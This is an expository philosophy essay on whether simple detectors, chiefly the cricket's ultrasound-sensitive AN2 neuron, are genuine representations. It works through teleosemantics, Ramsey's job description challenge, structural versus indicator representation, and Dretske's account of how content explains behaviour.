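# Are simple detectors in animals and neural networks genuine representations?

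## What is a detector, and what is in dispute about it?

In the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a detector is an internal mechanism that responds to one specific kind of stimulus and produces one specific effect. For example, field crickets have a neuron that fires when a hunting bat's ultrasound reaches their ears, and its firing makes a flying cricket turn away. Philosophers disagree about whether that firing represents a bat. Most who have written on the question treat it as a link in a causal chain, reliable and useful to the cricket, but no more about bats than the snap of a mousetrap is about mice. Others hold that the firing represents a bat, much as a belief or a sentence can, and that it is false when no bat is there. The same question arises for plants and bacteria, the early stages of human vision, and units in artificial neural networks that respond to a single property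 of their input.

### From the bat to the turn

Bats find flying insects in the dark by sending out pulses of ultrasound and listening for the echoes. Crickets that fly at night can hear those pulses, with ears that sit on their front legs. Marsat and Pollack (2012), in *Bursting neurons and ultrasound avoidance in crickets*, a review of the neurobiology, put the number of receptor cells in each ear at 60 to 70. About three-quarters of them respond best to the low frequencies of the crickets' own songs. The other 15 or so respond best to high frequencies, ultrasound included. (Estimates of the total vary: *Flupyradifurone impairs the processing of sound signals by the ascending interneurons* gives about 50, in the same proportion.) The ultrasound receptors excite Ascending Neuron 2, or AN2, of which the cricket has one on each side, and AN2 carries the signal up to the brain. Within 30 to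 40 milliseconds of the sound, the cricket steers away from it. The whole path runs:

bat → ultrasound → eardrum → receptor cells → AN2 → steering away

A cricket that turns early may escape a bat's notice altogether, because it should be able to hear many bats before they notice it. Marsat and Pollack collect estimates that a cricket can hear a bat 10 to 18 metres away, while many bats notice an insect only at 5 to 10 metres.

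In 1984, Tom Nolen and Ron Hoy established AN2's part in this. *The Neuroethology of Acoustic Startle and Escape in Flying Insects* (Hoy, Nolen and Brodfuehrer, 1989) describes the experiment. They tethered crickets of the species *Teleogryllus oceanicus* so that the animals beat their wings in place, put a microelectrode into the neuron (called int-1 in the paper), and recorded from the muscles that swing the abdomen like a rudder. When they played ultrasound, the neuron fired at 330 spikes per second and the steering muscles on the far side became active about 50 milliseconds later. They then repeated the sound while passing a current that made the neuron harder to excite. Its rate fell below 170 spikes per second and the muscles did not respond. On the next trial, without the current, the steering response came back.

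Nolen and Hoy ran the converse test without sound. A neuron tends to fire in rebound after a prolonged inhibitory current stops, and they used this effect to make the cell fire. Rebounds above 400 spikes per second activated the steering muscles, but those under 170 did not. They concluded that activity in this one neuron is necessary and sufficient to start the turn.

Philosophers who quote that conclusion tend to leave out its two conditions. The neuron has to fire at 180 to 200 spikes per second or more, and the cricket has to be flying. Hoy and colleagues report that in a cricket that is not flying, no amount of stimulation of the neuron activates the steering system. Marsat and Pollack allow for a much weaker response in walking crickets and none in resting ones. Flight doesn't change AN2's own response to sound, so the cricket must combine information about ultrasound and flight further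 along the pathway. The evidence suggests that this happens in the brain, because decapitated crickets can fly, sometimes for days, but no longer steer away from sound. According to *An auditory-responsive interneuron descending from the cricket brain*, nobody has yet identified the neurons in the brain that control the avoidance steering.

### Detectors, and how they differ from beliefs

This section's opening definition of a detector comes from Marc Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, the fullest defence of the claim that detectors represent. A detector is a state that is triggered by a particular kind of stimulus and has a very specific effect, which may be a movement or only a pattern of activity in the next neurons along. AN2 meets both conditions. Artiga adds that detectors tend to be largely innate, as AN2 is, but treats this as less central than the other two features.

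Many other things also qualify as detectors. A male silkmoth shows its full sexual behaviour in response to a single component of the female's scent. Fire ants carry dead nestmates away when they sense certain chemicals on the bodies. The Venus flytrap closes when an insect touches the hairs inside its leaves. Pressure sensors in human skin also qualify, as do the frog that snaps at small dark moving things and the bacterium that follows the Earth's magnetic field, two cases that philosophers have argued over for decades. Artiga now uses the term "detectors" for what other writers call "receptors" or "C-states".

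A state with one trigger and one effect looks very unlike a belief, which almost everyone in this debate accepts as the standard case of a representation. For example, nobody is born believing that it rained yesterday. Puddles, the sound of rain or a neighbour's remark can each cause that belief, and it can lead someone to take an umbrella, stay at home or conclude that the pavement is wet.

### What it would be for AN2 to represent

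In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga (2016) defines a representation as a state that stands for or is about something else and that can be accurate or inaccurate. Its content is the condition that has to hold for it to be accurate. If AN2's firing has the content "there is a bat nearby", then it is accurate when a bat is nearby. Otherwise it is inaccurate, and an inaccurate representation is called a misrepresentation.

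The vehicle is the physical item that carries the content. Martínez (2025) notes in the encyclopedia article *Mental Representation* that the word is useful for talking about such items before deciding what content they carry, or whether they carry any. In the cricket, the best candidate for a vehicle is a burst in the neuron AN2, which is a cluster of spikes a few milliseconds apart. AN2 also produces isolated spikes, but Marsat and Pollack found in experiments published in 2006 that only the bursts make the cricket steer. In later work they found that bursts with more spikes produce larger turns, while the firing rate inside a burst has no effect on the turn, even though that rate varies with the duration of the sound's peak. An experimenter could therefore infer the duration from the firing rate, but as far as anyone can tell, the cricket does not use that information to steer.

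None of this concerns conscious experience. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) sets consciousness aside at the start of his theory of content because much of what guides behaviour goes on without it. For example, a person walking down a busy street adjusts every step to the path and the people on it without attending to either. A philosopher who holds that AN2's firing represents a bat is not claiming that the cricket feels fear or anything else. Likewise, proof that crickets feel nothing would not settle whether the firing has content.

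### Carrying information

AN2's firing might be "about" bats in a statistical sense, which is the weakest sense. A state R carries information about a condition S if S is more or less likely when R occurs than it is overall, that is, if P(S given R) differs from P(S).

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a bat is near a flying cricket 1% of the time, that AN2 fires in 90% of the moments when a bat is near, and that it also fires in 5% of the moments when none is. Then, by Bayes' rule:

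P(bat given firing) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

Firing raises the probability of a bat from 1% to about 15%. Silence also carries information, because it lowers the probability to about 0.1%. Over 10,000 such moments the neuron would fire 585 times, and a bat would be near 90 of those times. So a state can carry a good deal of information about bats even if no bat is near more than four-fifths of the times it occurs. The cricket may still do well to turn every time the neuron fires, because a needless turn does it little harm and a missed bat can kill it.

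Information in this sense is too common to amount to representation. AN2's firing also raises the probability that it is night, and it raises the probability of ultrasound far more than the probability of a bat. The probabilities also don't make the 495 firings without a bat mistaken, since those firings only lower the correlation. This problem was most severe in an early theory of content from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who in 1981 required a lawful connection between a signal and what it carries information about. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that if the probability of a bat given the signal has to be 1, the signal could never occur falsely. Representation therefore requires something more than probabilities, which sets a standard that the neuron can fail to meet.

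### Functions, and the theory built on them

The usual candidate is biological function, the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. In Martínez's example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they are there because of the pumping. A heart therefore fails at its function if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently.

Many philosophers think a representation also needs a user. The number of rings in a tree trunk matches the tree's age, and a forester can count them, but nothing in the tree uses them to track its age. These philosophers therefore hold that a representation must have both a producer, the mechanism that generates it, and a consumer, the mechanism that uses it. Some call them the sender and receiver.

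Teleosemantic theories explain representation in these terms, and Ruth Millikan gave the first full formulation in 1984. In the version Artiga uses, a state R is a representation when three conditions hold: the producer has the function of generating R when some condition S obtains, the consumer has the function of bringing about some effect in response to R, and in normal conditions that effect succeeds only because S obtains. Some authors add that R must carry information about S. The cricket appears to meet every condition. AN2 has the function of firing when a bat is around, the motor system has the function of turning the cricket when AN2 fires, and turning away normally benefits the cricket because there is a bat to escape. If the theory is right, the firing is therefore a representation, and the same reasoning applies to nearly any detector that evolved because its effect suited its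 trigger.

That argument depends on a claim about evolutionary history, for which the evidence is indirect but fairly good. Crickets of one species live both in Australia, where there are many bats, and on islands in French Polynesia, where there are none. Marsat and Pollack report that the island crickets need louder ultrasound before AN2 fires and before they steer. Within a species, crickets that cannot fly are also less sensitive to ultrasound than those that can, though just as sensitive to cricket song. Comparing populations cannot rule out every other explanation, but this is the pattern we would expect if the sensitivity is for detecting bats. The consumer is less well understood, because the neurons that turn AN2's signal into steering remain unidentified. Teleosemantics requires only that some mechanism has that function, and the turn itself is good evidence that one does.

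### Whether it represents, and what

One can accept all of this and still be unsure what the firing represents. The candidates include a bat, a predator, and ultrasound of a certain loudness. Martínez calls this the content question and separates it from the status question of whether a state is a representation at all. Many theorists treat the two questions as largely independent, but others, including Shea, think a good answer has to address both at once.

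The distinction matters because people often mistake doubts about one question for doubts about the other. If "bat" and "ultrasound" fit the cricket's behaviour equally well, that raises a problem about what AN2 represents, but it would take a further argument to show that AN2 represents nothing. Such arguments exist. The main dispute about detectors is over status.

### Three positions

The received view, whose prominent defenders include Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla, is that detectors differ significantly from full-blown representations. Burge argues that we can assign accuracy conditions to simple sensory states, but that doing so adds nothing to an account of what the states respond to and what biological purpose the response serves. Rescorla makes the same argument about the honeybee's waggle dance. Biologists write that the dance represents the location of food, but he thinks they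 could say everything they mean in terms of reliable correlations and biological functions. William Ramsey, another critic of treating detectors as representations, asks what job a detector does that would make it one.

Scientists' own usage fits the liberal view. Artiga cites a vision textbook in which Stephen Palmer describes the firing rates of the eye's receptors as the "first representation" of optical information in the visual system. Burge, by contrast, gives the pattern of light intensities that the retina registers as an example of something that does not represent. Artiga concedes that the scientists may be speaking loosely, so their choice of words is at most a reason to take the liberal view seriously.

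On the liberal view, many detectors are representations, though some may work in ways that do not fit the account. A good number of liberals hold this view without enthusiasm. Millikan accepts her theory's implication that detectors represent, but she counts them as representations only "in the way zero is a number". Zero meets the definition, but it is hardly what anyone had in mind when setting out to explain numbers. In his later work, Dretske also allowed that innate detectors represent, but he denied that their content explains what the animal does. These liberals treat the cricket as a marginal case that their theories happen to include.

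The strong liberal view is that many detectors are full, not marginal, instances of representation. Artiga holds this view and regards a recent paper by Todd Ganson as defending something similar. He grants that beliefs are more flexible than detectors and that some representations are conscious or have a language-like structure, but he treats these as differences among representations. He thinks that counting AN2 as representing is no objection to a theory, and that a theory that excludes it is incomplete.

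Shea doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. He accepts that some processes in plants, and perhaps some hormones, represent. But his theory deals with systems that reach the same outcome across a range of inputs and circumstances, and he suspects that many detectors are too rigid to belong to such a system.

### Three tests

Almost nobody disputes that classical teleosemantics implies that detectors represent, but this cannot settle whether they do. Liberals accept the conclusion because they think teleosemantics is our best theory of representation. Some opponents are convinced that detectors do not represent, and infer that the theory is false. Others, such as Karen Neander, Peter Schulte and Patrick Butlin, keep the theory but add a condition that excludes detectors.

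Artiga therefore tries to make the case without relying on any one theory. He takes three features that philosophers usually regard as central to representations and asks whether detectors have them:

1. Attributing content to the state helps to explain behaviour.
2. Attributing content to the state guides research in useful ways.
3. The state can be false.

The first test matters most, because most critics think detectors fail it. We explain why Linnaeus went to Lapland by citing his belief that there were interesting plants there. Artiga has to show that "AN2's firing represented a bat" similarly helps explain why the cricket turned, and that the causal chain from ultrasound to muscle does not already fully explain the turn.

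For the second test, Artiga cites the discovery about bursts. Researchers who thought AN2 was signalling something asked which part of its activity was the signal, and found that it was the bursts and not isolated spikes. The example is suggestive but does not settle much, because a researcher with no interest in content could have asked which firing patterns drive the muscles and which sounds produce those patterns, and would have run much the same experiments.

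The third test looks easy to pass. If AN2's firing means that a bat is near, then it was false in every one of Nolen and Hoy's trials, where a loudspeaker produced the ultrasound or an electrode produced the firing. The received view and the liberal view differ on whether those firings were literally false or the mechanism just went off without its usual cause. Critics can also reject the list as too short. Several require that a representation be decoupled, meaning not tied to one stimulus and one response, and by that standard a detector could pass all three tests and still not represent.

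## What job must a state do to represent something?

Even if AN2's firing passed all three of Artiga's tests, one could still ask what it does inside the cricket that makes it a representation as well as a cause. William Ramsey used this question to challenge the view that detectors are representations in *Are Receptors Representations?* (2003). In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he calls it the job description challenge: anyone who says that a physical state represents something has to explain how it serves as a representation in its system.

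### The challenge

The book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, explains the challenge with a comparison. Suppose a biologist claims that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says that it only absorbs a certain chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so the biologist has described a sponge. Similarly, a scientist who says that a neuron represents bats has to show that the neuron does something we can recognise as representing. The explanation has to be causal or computational, because there is no little reader in the head to interpret the neuron. It also has to show that the state's content is relevant to how the system uses the state.

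A theory of content does not automatically explain what job a state must do to represent something. We can use a compass needle to find north because its position depends on the direction of magnetic north. But someone could understand that dependence perfectly without knowing that people use the needle to find their way. Ward (2026) follows Ramsey in separating what makes a state function as a representation from the questions that arise once we assume that it is one. This is close to the distinction between status and content. Ramsey complains that philosophers have worked hard on content and taken status for granted.

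Ramsey thinks the two best-known theories of content fail the challenge for opposite reasons. Millikan holds that a representation needs a consumer, but he thinks she leaves unclear what it means for one part of a brain to consume a representation. Dretske describes a fully mechanical role, but Ramsey sees no reason to call that role representing.

Ramsey doesn't offer his own definition of representation. He thinks our ordinary concept covers a loose family of things, and that definitions of it tend to count too many things as representations. For example, the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y for some process if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. In Ramsey's example, his digestion takes in a beer and then behaves in a way that depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his last meal.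 Ramsey prefers to look at what a supposed representation does in a particular theory and ask whether we would naturally describe that as representing, which he admits is a judgement call.

### The complaint about receptors

According to what Ramsey calls the receptor notion, a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists some of the states that Ramsey thinks people call representations on this basis: cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in the frog that respond to flies, and the Venus flytrap's mechanism for detecting prey. In his 2003 paper, Ramsey observed that researchers often assume that neurons represent and go straight to asking whether single cells or whole populations do the encoding.

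Ramsey thinks these states are only relays. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the point with an automatic tap, whose infrared sensor responds to a pair of hands and turns on the water, as the handle does on an ordinary tap. We can explain how the water comes on without saying that the sensor recognises hands, just as we can without saying that the handle represents anything. Mark Sprevak, who criticises the argument in a review of Ramsey's book, summarises Ramsey's claim as the view that mental representations are "wheels that do not turn anything" in psychological explanations.

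Ramsey also complains that the receptor notion makes a major scientific hypothesis trivial. The representational theory of mind says that thinking and perceiving work by means of internal representations, and it should be possible for that to be false. Ramsey imagines a rival theory that explains some mental capacity in purely mechanical terms. The mechanism would presumably have internal states that particular inputs trigger. By the receptor notion, those states represent the inputs, so the rival theory is representational after all. The representational theory of mind then amounts only to the claim that cognition involves states that specific conditions trigger.

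This is a good argument against the bare receptor notion, but few liberals rely on that notion. Teleosemantics also requires a producer and a consumer with the right functions, so it doesn't count a window broken by a stone as representing the stone. It still counts a great many states as representations, but that doesn't make the concept empty, just as the concept of a cell remained useful after biologists found cells in every plant and animal.

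Morgan also argues that Ramsey shows, at most, that responding reliably to something and having the system use that response is not enough to make a state a representation. The state could still represent because of something else about it. For example, fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat. The fly may also be using these neurons as a source of information about where the heat is. Similarly, someone who reads a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella also learns how likely it is to rain. Morgan notes that Sprevak makes essentially the same criticism.

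Ramsey himself accepts that two kinds of state meet the challenge, input-output representations and structural representations. Liberals have argued that detectors belong to each kind.

### The arguments and values of a calculation

An adding machine is the standard example of input-output representation. Numbers are abstract, so a machine can't manipulate them directly, but it can manipulate physical states that stand for them. The machine adds if, whenever it starts with the states for two numbers, it produces the state for their sum. If it starts with the states for 2 and 3, it has to finish in the state for 5. If we ignore what the states stand for, we can still describe wheels turning or voltages changing, but we can't say that the machine got the sum right.

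The same applies to the parts of a larger machine. Suppose a machine multiplies by repeated addition. To work out 3 × 4, it sends 0 and 4 to an adder and gets back 4, then sends 4 and 4 and gets back 8, then sends 8 and 4 and gets back 12. The user sees only the 12, but an engineer can't explain how the adder helps the machine multiply without saying that the intermediate states stand for 4 and 8. Ramsey thinks that many theories of the mind treat internal states in this way. For example, he describes a theory of how we perceive shape from shading as a theory of how we convert representations of shading into representations of shape.

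Artiga argues that detectors do the same job. We want to explain how crickets avoid bats, a capacity described distally (in terms of things out in the world). He thinks we cannot understand how they do this unless we suppose that their receptor cells represent ultrasound and AN2 represents bats. He adds that some of the early visual states in Ramsey's shading example may well be detectors.

Artiga argues that the case for input-output representations doesn't require the final output to represent anything, as long as we describe that output distally. This answers the possible objection that an adding machine produces a representation, while the cricket produces a turn. He adds that if the output had to be a representation, every input-output representation would depend on some other representation, so only structural representations could exist on their own.

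This reply works, but it makes the argument depend heavily on how we describe the task. Even in a computer, the mechanism alone does not determine what its states stand for. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if a low voltage does. If the cricket's task is to turn away from loud ultrasound, we can explain how it does this without mentioning bats, so Artiga needs the task to be avoiding bats.

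The evolutionary evidence favours Artiga's description, because crickets on islands without bats are less sensitive to ultrasound. But a mousetrap also has a task that involves something out in the world, so by the same reasoning the plate that releases its spring represents a mouse. Artiga could accept this, but most of his opponents would take it as proof that having such a task is not enough to make something a representation.

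Assigning content also explains more about an adding machine than about a simple detector. A single assignment of states to numbers explains the machine's results for every pair of numbers it can handle. For a detector with two states, the assignment covers only two cases, which we could list just as easily.

Morgan doubts that input-output representation is a sound notion. Researchers break a complex task into simpler ones to explain it without assuming an intelligent agent inside the system. He thinks this works only if the simpler parts do not have to represent what the whole system deals with. The multiplying machine is a problem for this objection, since its adder deals with numbers just as the whole machine does.

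Klein and Clutton's *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge* distinguishes exoteric semantics, which concerns what a representation means within a computational framework, from esoteric semantics, which concerns its relation to the world. They argue that the challenge is best understood as a question about how the two interact. The adding machine mainly illustrates exoteric semantics, but the claim that AN2 represents bats needs esoteric semantics as well. Artiga's argument therefore gives Ramsey reason to specify which tasks count, but it doesn't establish that the cricket's task does.

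### Maps

Ramsey places more weight on structural representations, which work like maps. Suppose a walker knows that a spring lies 3 km east of her camp and that a village lies 4 km north of the spring. She marks the three places on paper at a scale of 1 cm to 1 km and measures 5 cm from the camp to the village, so the direct route is 5 km. She can work out this distance from the paper, although nobody had measured it on the ground, because the distances between the marks stand in the same relations as the distances between the places. If she had drawn the village 1 cm too far north, she would have measured about 5.8 cm, and at 2 cm too far, about 6.7 cm.

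Mathematicians call this kind of match a homomorphism. It assigns each thing in the world to an element of the map so that whenever a given relation holds between things, a corresponding relation holds between their elements. Several things can share one element, which is why a map can leave out detail. An isomorphism is stricter because it also pairs things and elements one to one, with nothing left over.

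Structural matches are easy to find. A map of the New York subway has the same pattern of connections as the stations, but it might also have the same pattern as some group of neurons in a reader's brain. Morgan points out that the map surely doesn't represent those neurons. The intentions of the people who make and use a printed map settle what it represents. For a map inside a rat's brain, Ramsey says that what it represents depends on what we are trying to explain. If we are explaining how the rat finds its way home, the map represents the rat's surroundings. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists studied the rats.

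He thinks the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel has a better account. According to Gallistel, one system represents another if three conditions hold:

1. There is a homomorphism between the two systems.
2. Causal influence from the represented system creates and maintains the match.
3. The representing system helps to control behaviour towards the represented one.

None of this requires a mind to read the map. Ramsey illustrates this with toy cars on an S-shaped road. One car has a rod that, when pushed inwards, turns the steering wheel the opposite way. Another has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels. Ramsey thinks the groove stands in for the road because it guides the car by having the road's shape, while the rod only relays the push to the steering wheel.

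He uses this contrast to divide cognitive science. He thinks classical theories, which explain thought as the manipulation of symbols, tend to posit internal maps or models, while connectionist theories, which explain it through networks of simple connected units, mostly posit receptors. Morgan disputes this. In networks that have learned to sort things into categories, the distances between patterns of activity reflect how similar the categories are. In some models of eye control, the network's activity can settle anywhere along a line, and its position on the line tracks where the eyes are pointing.

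### Is a detector a very small map?

Morgan mainly argues that receptors and structural representations are the same thing. He starts with measuring instruments. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the relations between its positions match the relations between temperatures. A fuel gauge matches the amount of fuel in the same way. A car's oil light has only two states, but the difference between on and off still mirrors the difference between too little oil and enough, which is a very simple homomorphism. Morgan concludes that the oil light makes fewer distinctions than the fuel gauge but is just as much a measuring instrument. By the same reasoning, AN2 mirrors the difference between a bat being present and absent.

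Morgan argues that the converse holds too, because a structural representation in Gallistel's sense has to respond to what it represents. His main example is circadian clocks, biochemical cycles of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the day. Gallistel counts them as representations, and so does Dretske, whose theory is the best-developed version of the receptor notion. Plants have them too, and Ramsey told Morgan in personal communication that plant clocks might count as structural representations. By contrast, a Somalian cavefish that has evolved for millions of years without sunlight has a "clock" with a 47-hour cycle. This clock helps regulate the fish's metabolism but doesn't track anything outside the fish, so it represents nothing on either account.

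The converse claim is the weaker half of Morgan's case. Ramsey's groove does not clearly satisfy Gallistel's second condition, because the road has no influence on it. Someone made the groove to fit the road, and it would keep its shape if we moved the car. The walker's map is similar. So it seems that a structure can guide behaviour without responding to what it stands for, which no detector can do. But the question about the cricket depends on the other half of the case, the claim that every detector is a simple structural representation.

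Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski reject that claim in *Structural Representations: Causally Relevant and Different from Detectors* (2017). They argue that the similarity between the two structures must also cause the system's success. We can test this by changing how similar the structures are and seeing whether the system does better or worse. The walker's map passes because her estimate gets worse the further the village is drawn from its correct position. In their view, a detector succeeds instead because its state occurs together with a certain condition, and any similarity is a by-product.

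This seems right for a detector with just two states, because the only relation between them is that they are different. Suppose AN2 fired when the cricket was safe and went silent when a bat approached. Its two states would still differ, so the structures would match as well as before, but the cricket would turn at the wrong times.

Graded detectors are harder to exclude. Take a hypothetical fly whose temperature neuron fires at 10, 20, 30 and 40 spikes per second at 20, 25, 30 and 35 degrees. Given two places, the fly goes to the one where the neuron fires less, so it always chooses the cooler one. If we swap the firing rates for 25 and 30 degrees, it chooses wrongly for one of the six possible pairs of temperatures. If we reverse the whole order, it gets all six wrong. So the degree of similarity between firing rates and temperatures affects how well the fly does, just as similarity does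 for the walker. This supports Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro's argument in *Structural and Indicator Representations: A Difference in Degree, Not Kind* (2021) that there is no sharp boundary between structural and indicator representations.

The example depends on the fly comparing one firing rate with another. If each rate triggered its own fixed movement, we could explain the fly's success one rate at a time, without mentioning the relations between the rates. It isn't clear which of these is true of AN2, because the answer depends on steering neurons that nobody has yet identified. The cricket's brain uses a relation between the states of the left and right AN2 if it compares them to choose a direction, but not if each AN2 independently drives the steering muscles on the opposite side.

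Marco Facchin draws a more radical conclusion in *Structural Representations Do Not Meet the Job Description Challenge* (2021). He uses Gładziejewski's demanding definition, which requires a structural representation to share its target's structure, guide action, be usable when the target is absent, and allow the system to detect its own errors. Facchin argues that some receptors meet all four conditions. Because he agrees with Ramsey that receptors only pass causes along, he infers that structural representations don't meet the challenge either.

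Morgan and Facchin both liken receptors to maps, which can support opposite conclusions. Someone confident that internal maps represent can infer that detectors do too, while someone confident that detectors don't represent can infer that internal maps don't either. Ramsey's position, that maps represent but no detectors do, is difficult to maintain. It would be better to distinguish systems that use the relations among their states from systems that use each state separately, which would group some detectors with maps.

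### Does the everyday notion matter?

In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi defends the scientists who call receptors representations. The paper keeps the receptor notion but adds the background condition that people ascribe natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This would explain why scientists say that a frog's cell represents a fly but don't accept the absurd consequences that Ramsey draws from the receptor notion. It is a plausible account of how scientists talk, but Ramsey wants to know what a state does inside the system. The sensor in an automatic tap and the trigger hairs of a Venus flytrap do very similar jobs, so if only the hairs count as representations, it must be for some reason other than the job they do.

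Rupert (2018) challenges Ramsey's method more directly, by denying that a scientific posit has to match the everyday notion of representation. Other sciences already use concepts that differ from everyday ones. In physics, for example, a person holding a heavy box motionless does no work on it, and nobody thinks this is a reason to abandon the physicist's concept of work.

Ramsey anticipates this kind of objection. He imagines someone proposing a representational theory of disease but using "representation" to mean viruses and bacteria. The theory would explain illness, but representation would play no part in the explanation. He also argues that scientists who posit representations rely on what we ordinarily associate with them. For example, they expect to explain some mistakes as the result of false representations, and they couldn't do this with a technical notion that made falsehood impossible.

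These arguments show that a scientist cannot call something a representation while discarding everything the word ordinarily implies, but not that our intuitions should decide each case. Ramsey himself allows that scientific notions of representation can be somewhat technical. The oddness of saying that a neuron in a cricket represents a bat is weak evidence that it doesn't. To meet the rest of the challenge, a detector must have the features that Morgan identifies as central to Ramsey's account: it is about something, it can misrepresent, and its content is relevant to what it causes. The last requirement is the hardest for detectors to meet, because ultrasound seems to lead to muscle movement in the same way whether or not AN2's firing means anything.

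## How could a detector's content explain behaviour?

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is the best-known attempt to show how the content of an internal state, and not only its physical properties, could help to explain what an animal does. But he denied that the content of innate detectors such as AN2 explains the behaviour they cause. Anyone who wants to use his theory to defend such detectors has to show that he was wrong to exclude them.

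Dretske started from a problem about people. Suppose a man walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is beer in the fridge. He also walks there because nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and a biologist could in principle trace those impulses without mentioning beer. Lockery and Stich explain in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) that Dretske wanted to show that both explanations can be right. Showing that the belief has a content and causes the walking isn't enough, because a thing can have a meaning that makes no difference to its effects. In Dretske's example, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, which would break whatever her words meant.

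### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske treats behaviour as the process of an internal state causing a movement, not as the movement itself. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves, but that is not something she does. When she turns the steering wheel to avoid a child, a state inside her causes the movement. If we call the internal state R and the movement E, the behaviour is R's causing E, so explaining the behaviour means explaining why R causes E.

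The question could be about a behaviour's triggering cause or its structuring cause. Lockery and Stich imagine a house where the garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause because it sets the process off. But this doesn't explain why the thermostat operates the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. Whatever led to the connection is the structuring cause. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske applies the distinction to a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

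Dretske thinks content does its explanatory work among the structuring causes. An engineer wires the strip to the furnace because the strip's curvature indicates the temperature, meaning that it correlates reliably with it. So what the strip indicates helps to explain why its bending turns on the furnace. Dretske calls this recruitment, and he thinks learning can do it without an engineer. Lockery and Stich describe how this works in a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on:

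1. The light (S) reliably produces some state R in the rat's brain. At first R has no effect on whether the rat presses the lever.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever (E) while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
3. After enough rewards, R causes E.

If the food had not depended on the light, R would not have come to cause E. So R causes the rat to press partly because R indicates the light. According to Dretske, R thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and a state with that function represents the light. R can also misrepresent, because it can fail at its function. For example, a fault in the rat's eye might produce R in the dark.

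Dretske meant this as an account of belief, but critics have found it a poor one. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes the common complaint that he explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how content contributes to each particular movement. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, adds that a belief has no fixed effect. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, return the insult, plan his revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. If learning recruited R to cause one movement, that cannot explain why R now causes a different one. Lockery and Stich conclude that the account fits what we know of conditioning but leaves out necessary features of human thought.

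A detector has one specific effect, so the problem of varying effects doesn't arise for it. Dretske's model therefore fits AN2 better than it fits the belief about the beer, as long as natural selection can recruit a state the way training does.

### Why Dretske excluded innate responses

Artiga argues that a detector's content can explain behaviour by being a structuring cause, which helps explain why the detector's activity produces that behaviour. Ancestral crickets benefited from turning away when a bat was near. Natural selection favoured those in which the activity of the neuron AN2 correlated with bats and also caused a turn, and today's crickets have inherited the connection. So AN2's activity makes crickets turn partly because it indicated bats in their ancestors.

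Dretske accepts that selection can recruit a state because of what it indicates, but he thinks what the state indicates then stops mattering to the behaviour. He imagines that, through a recent freak of nature, the signal that has indicated a hungry bat to moths comes to indicate a receptive mate instead. The moths would still take evasive action, so he concludes that they respond to the signal and not to what it indicates.

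In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson contrasts innate avoidance with learned avoidance. A predator that has had bad experiences with wasps learns to avoid their stripes. If all the striped insects around it became harmless, it would usually start eating them again in time, as long as it still tried one occasionally and avoiding them had not become a habit. But no predator can learn by trial and error to avoid a frog whose poison kills at the first bite. Its avoidance of the frog's bright colours has to be innate, and it will keep avoiding them even if every brightly coloured frog in the area is now harmless.

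Artiga replies that the moth example works only because Dretske stipulates that the change is too recent for selection to have acted. If we stipulate the same for learning, the predator that learned to avoid wasps will also go on avoiding stripes after they stop indicating a sting. Any cause will look irrelevant if we change it and don't wait for the change to have an effect. Over enough generations, selection does adjust innate responses, as it seems to have done in the less sensitive crickets on islands without bats.

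This is a good answer to the thought experiment, but learning and selection still differ in one way. The predator that relearns is the same animal throughout, whereas the island crickets became less sensitive because some crickets left more descendants than others. What a signal indicates therefore becomes relevant to one animal's life through learning, and to a population's history through selection. The difference matters to Dretske because he wanted to explain why a particular person goes to the kitchen.

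### Can selection explain what one cricket does?

Dretske also argued that selection cannot explain why an individual has its traits. A basketball club's preference for tall players explains why everyone in the team is tall, but not why any one of them is. Similarly, selection might explain why most crickets have the connection from AN2 to steering without explaining why any particular cricket has it. If so, selection can't explain that cricket's behaviour either.

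Artiga responds that most philosophers now accept that selection can explain why new kinds of trait arise, as well as how common they are. He adds that Dretske's model only needs selection to explain why a trait persists. Macpherson reports in *The Power of Natural Selection* that Dretske defended his theory of consciousness by arguing that natural selection can create new features. But the issue here is whether selection explains why a particular individual has a trait, and Artiga concedes in a footnote that philosophers still disagree about that.

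The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober gives the main argument that selection does not explain why an individual animal has its traits. In the cricket's case, if selection had favoured crickets that ignore ultrasound, this cricket's parents might have died without breeding, and it would never have existed. Or they might have bred anyway and passed on the tendency to steer away. In neither case would this cricket have ignored ultrasound, so Sober concludes that selection does not explain why it steers away from the sound instead of ignoring it.

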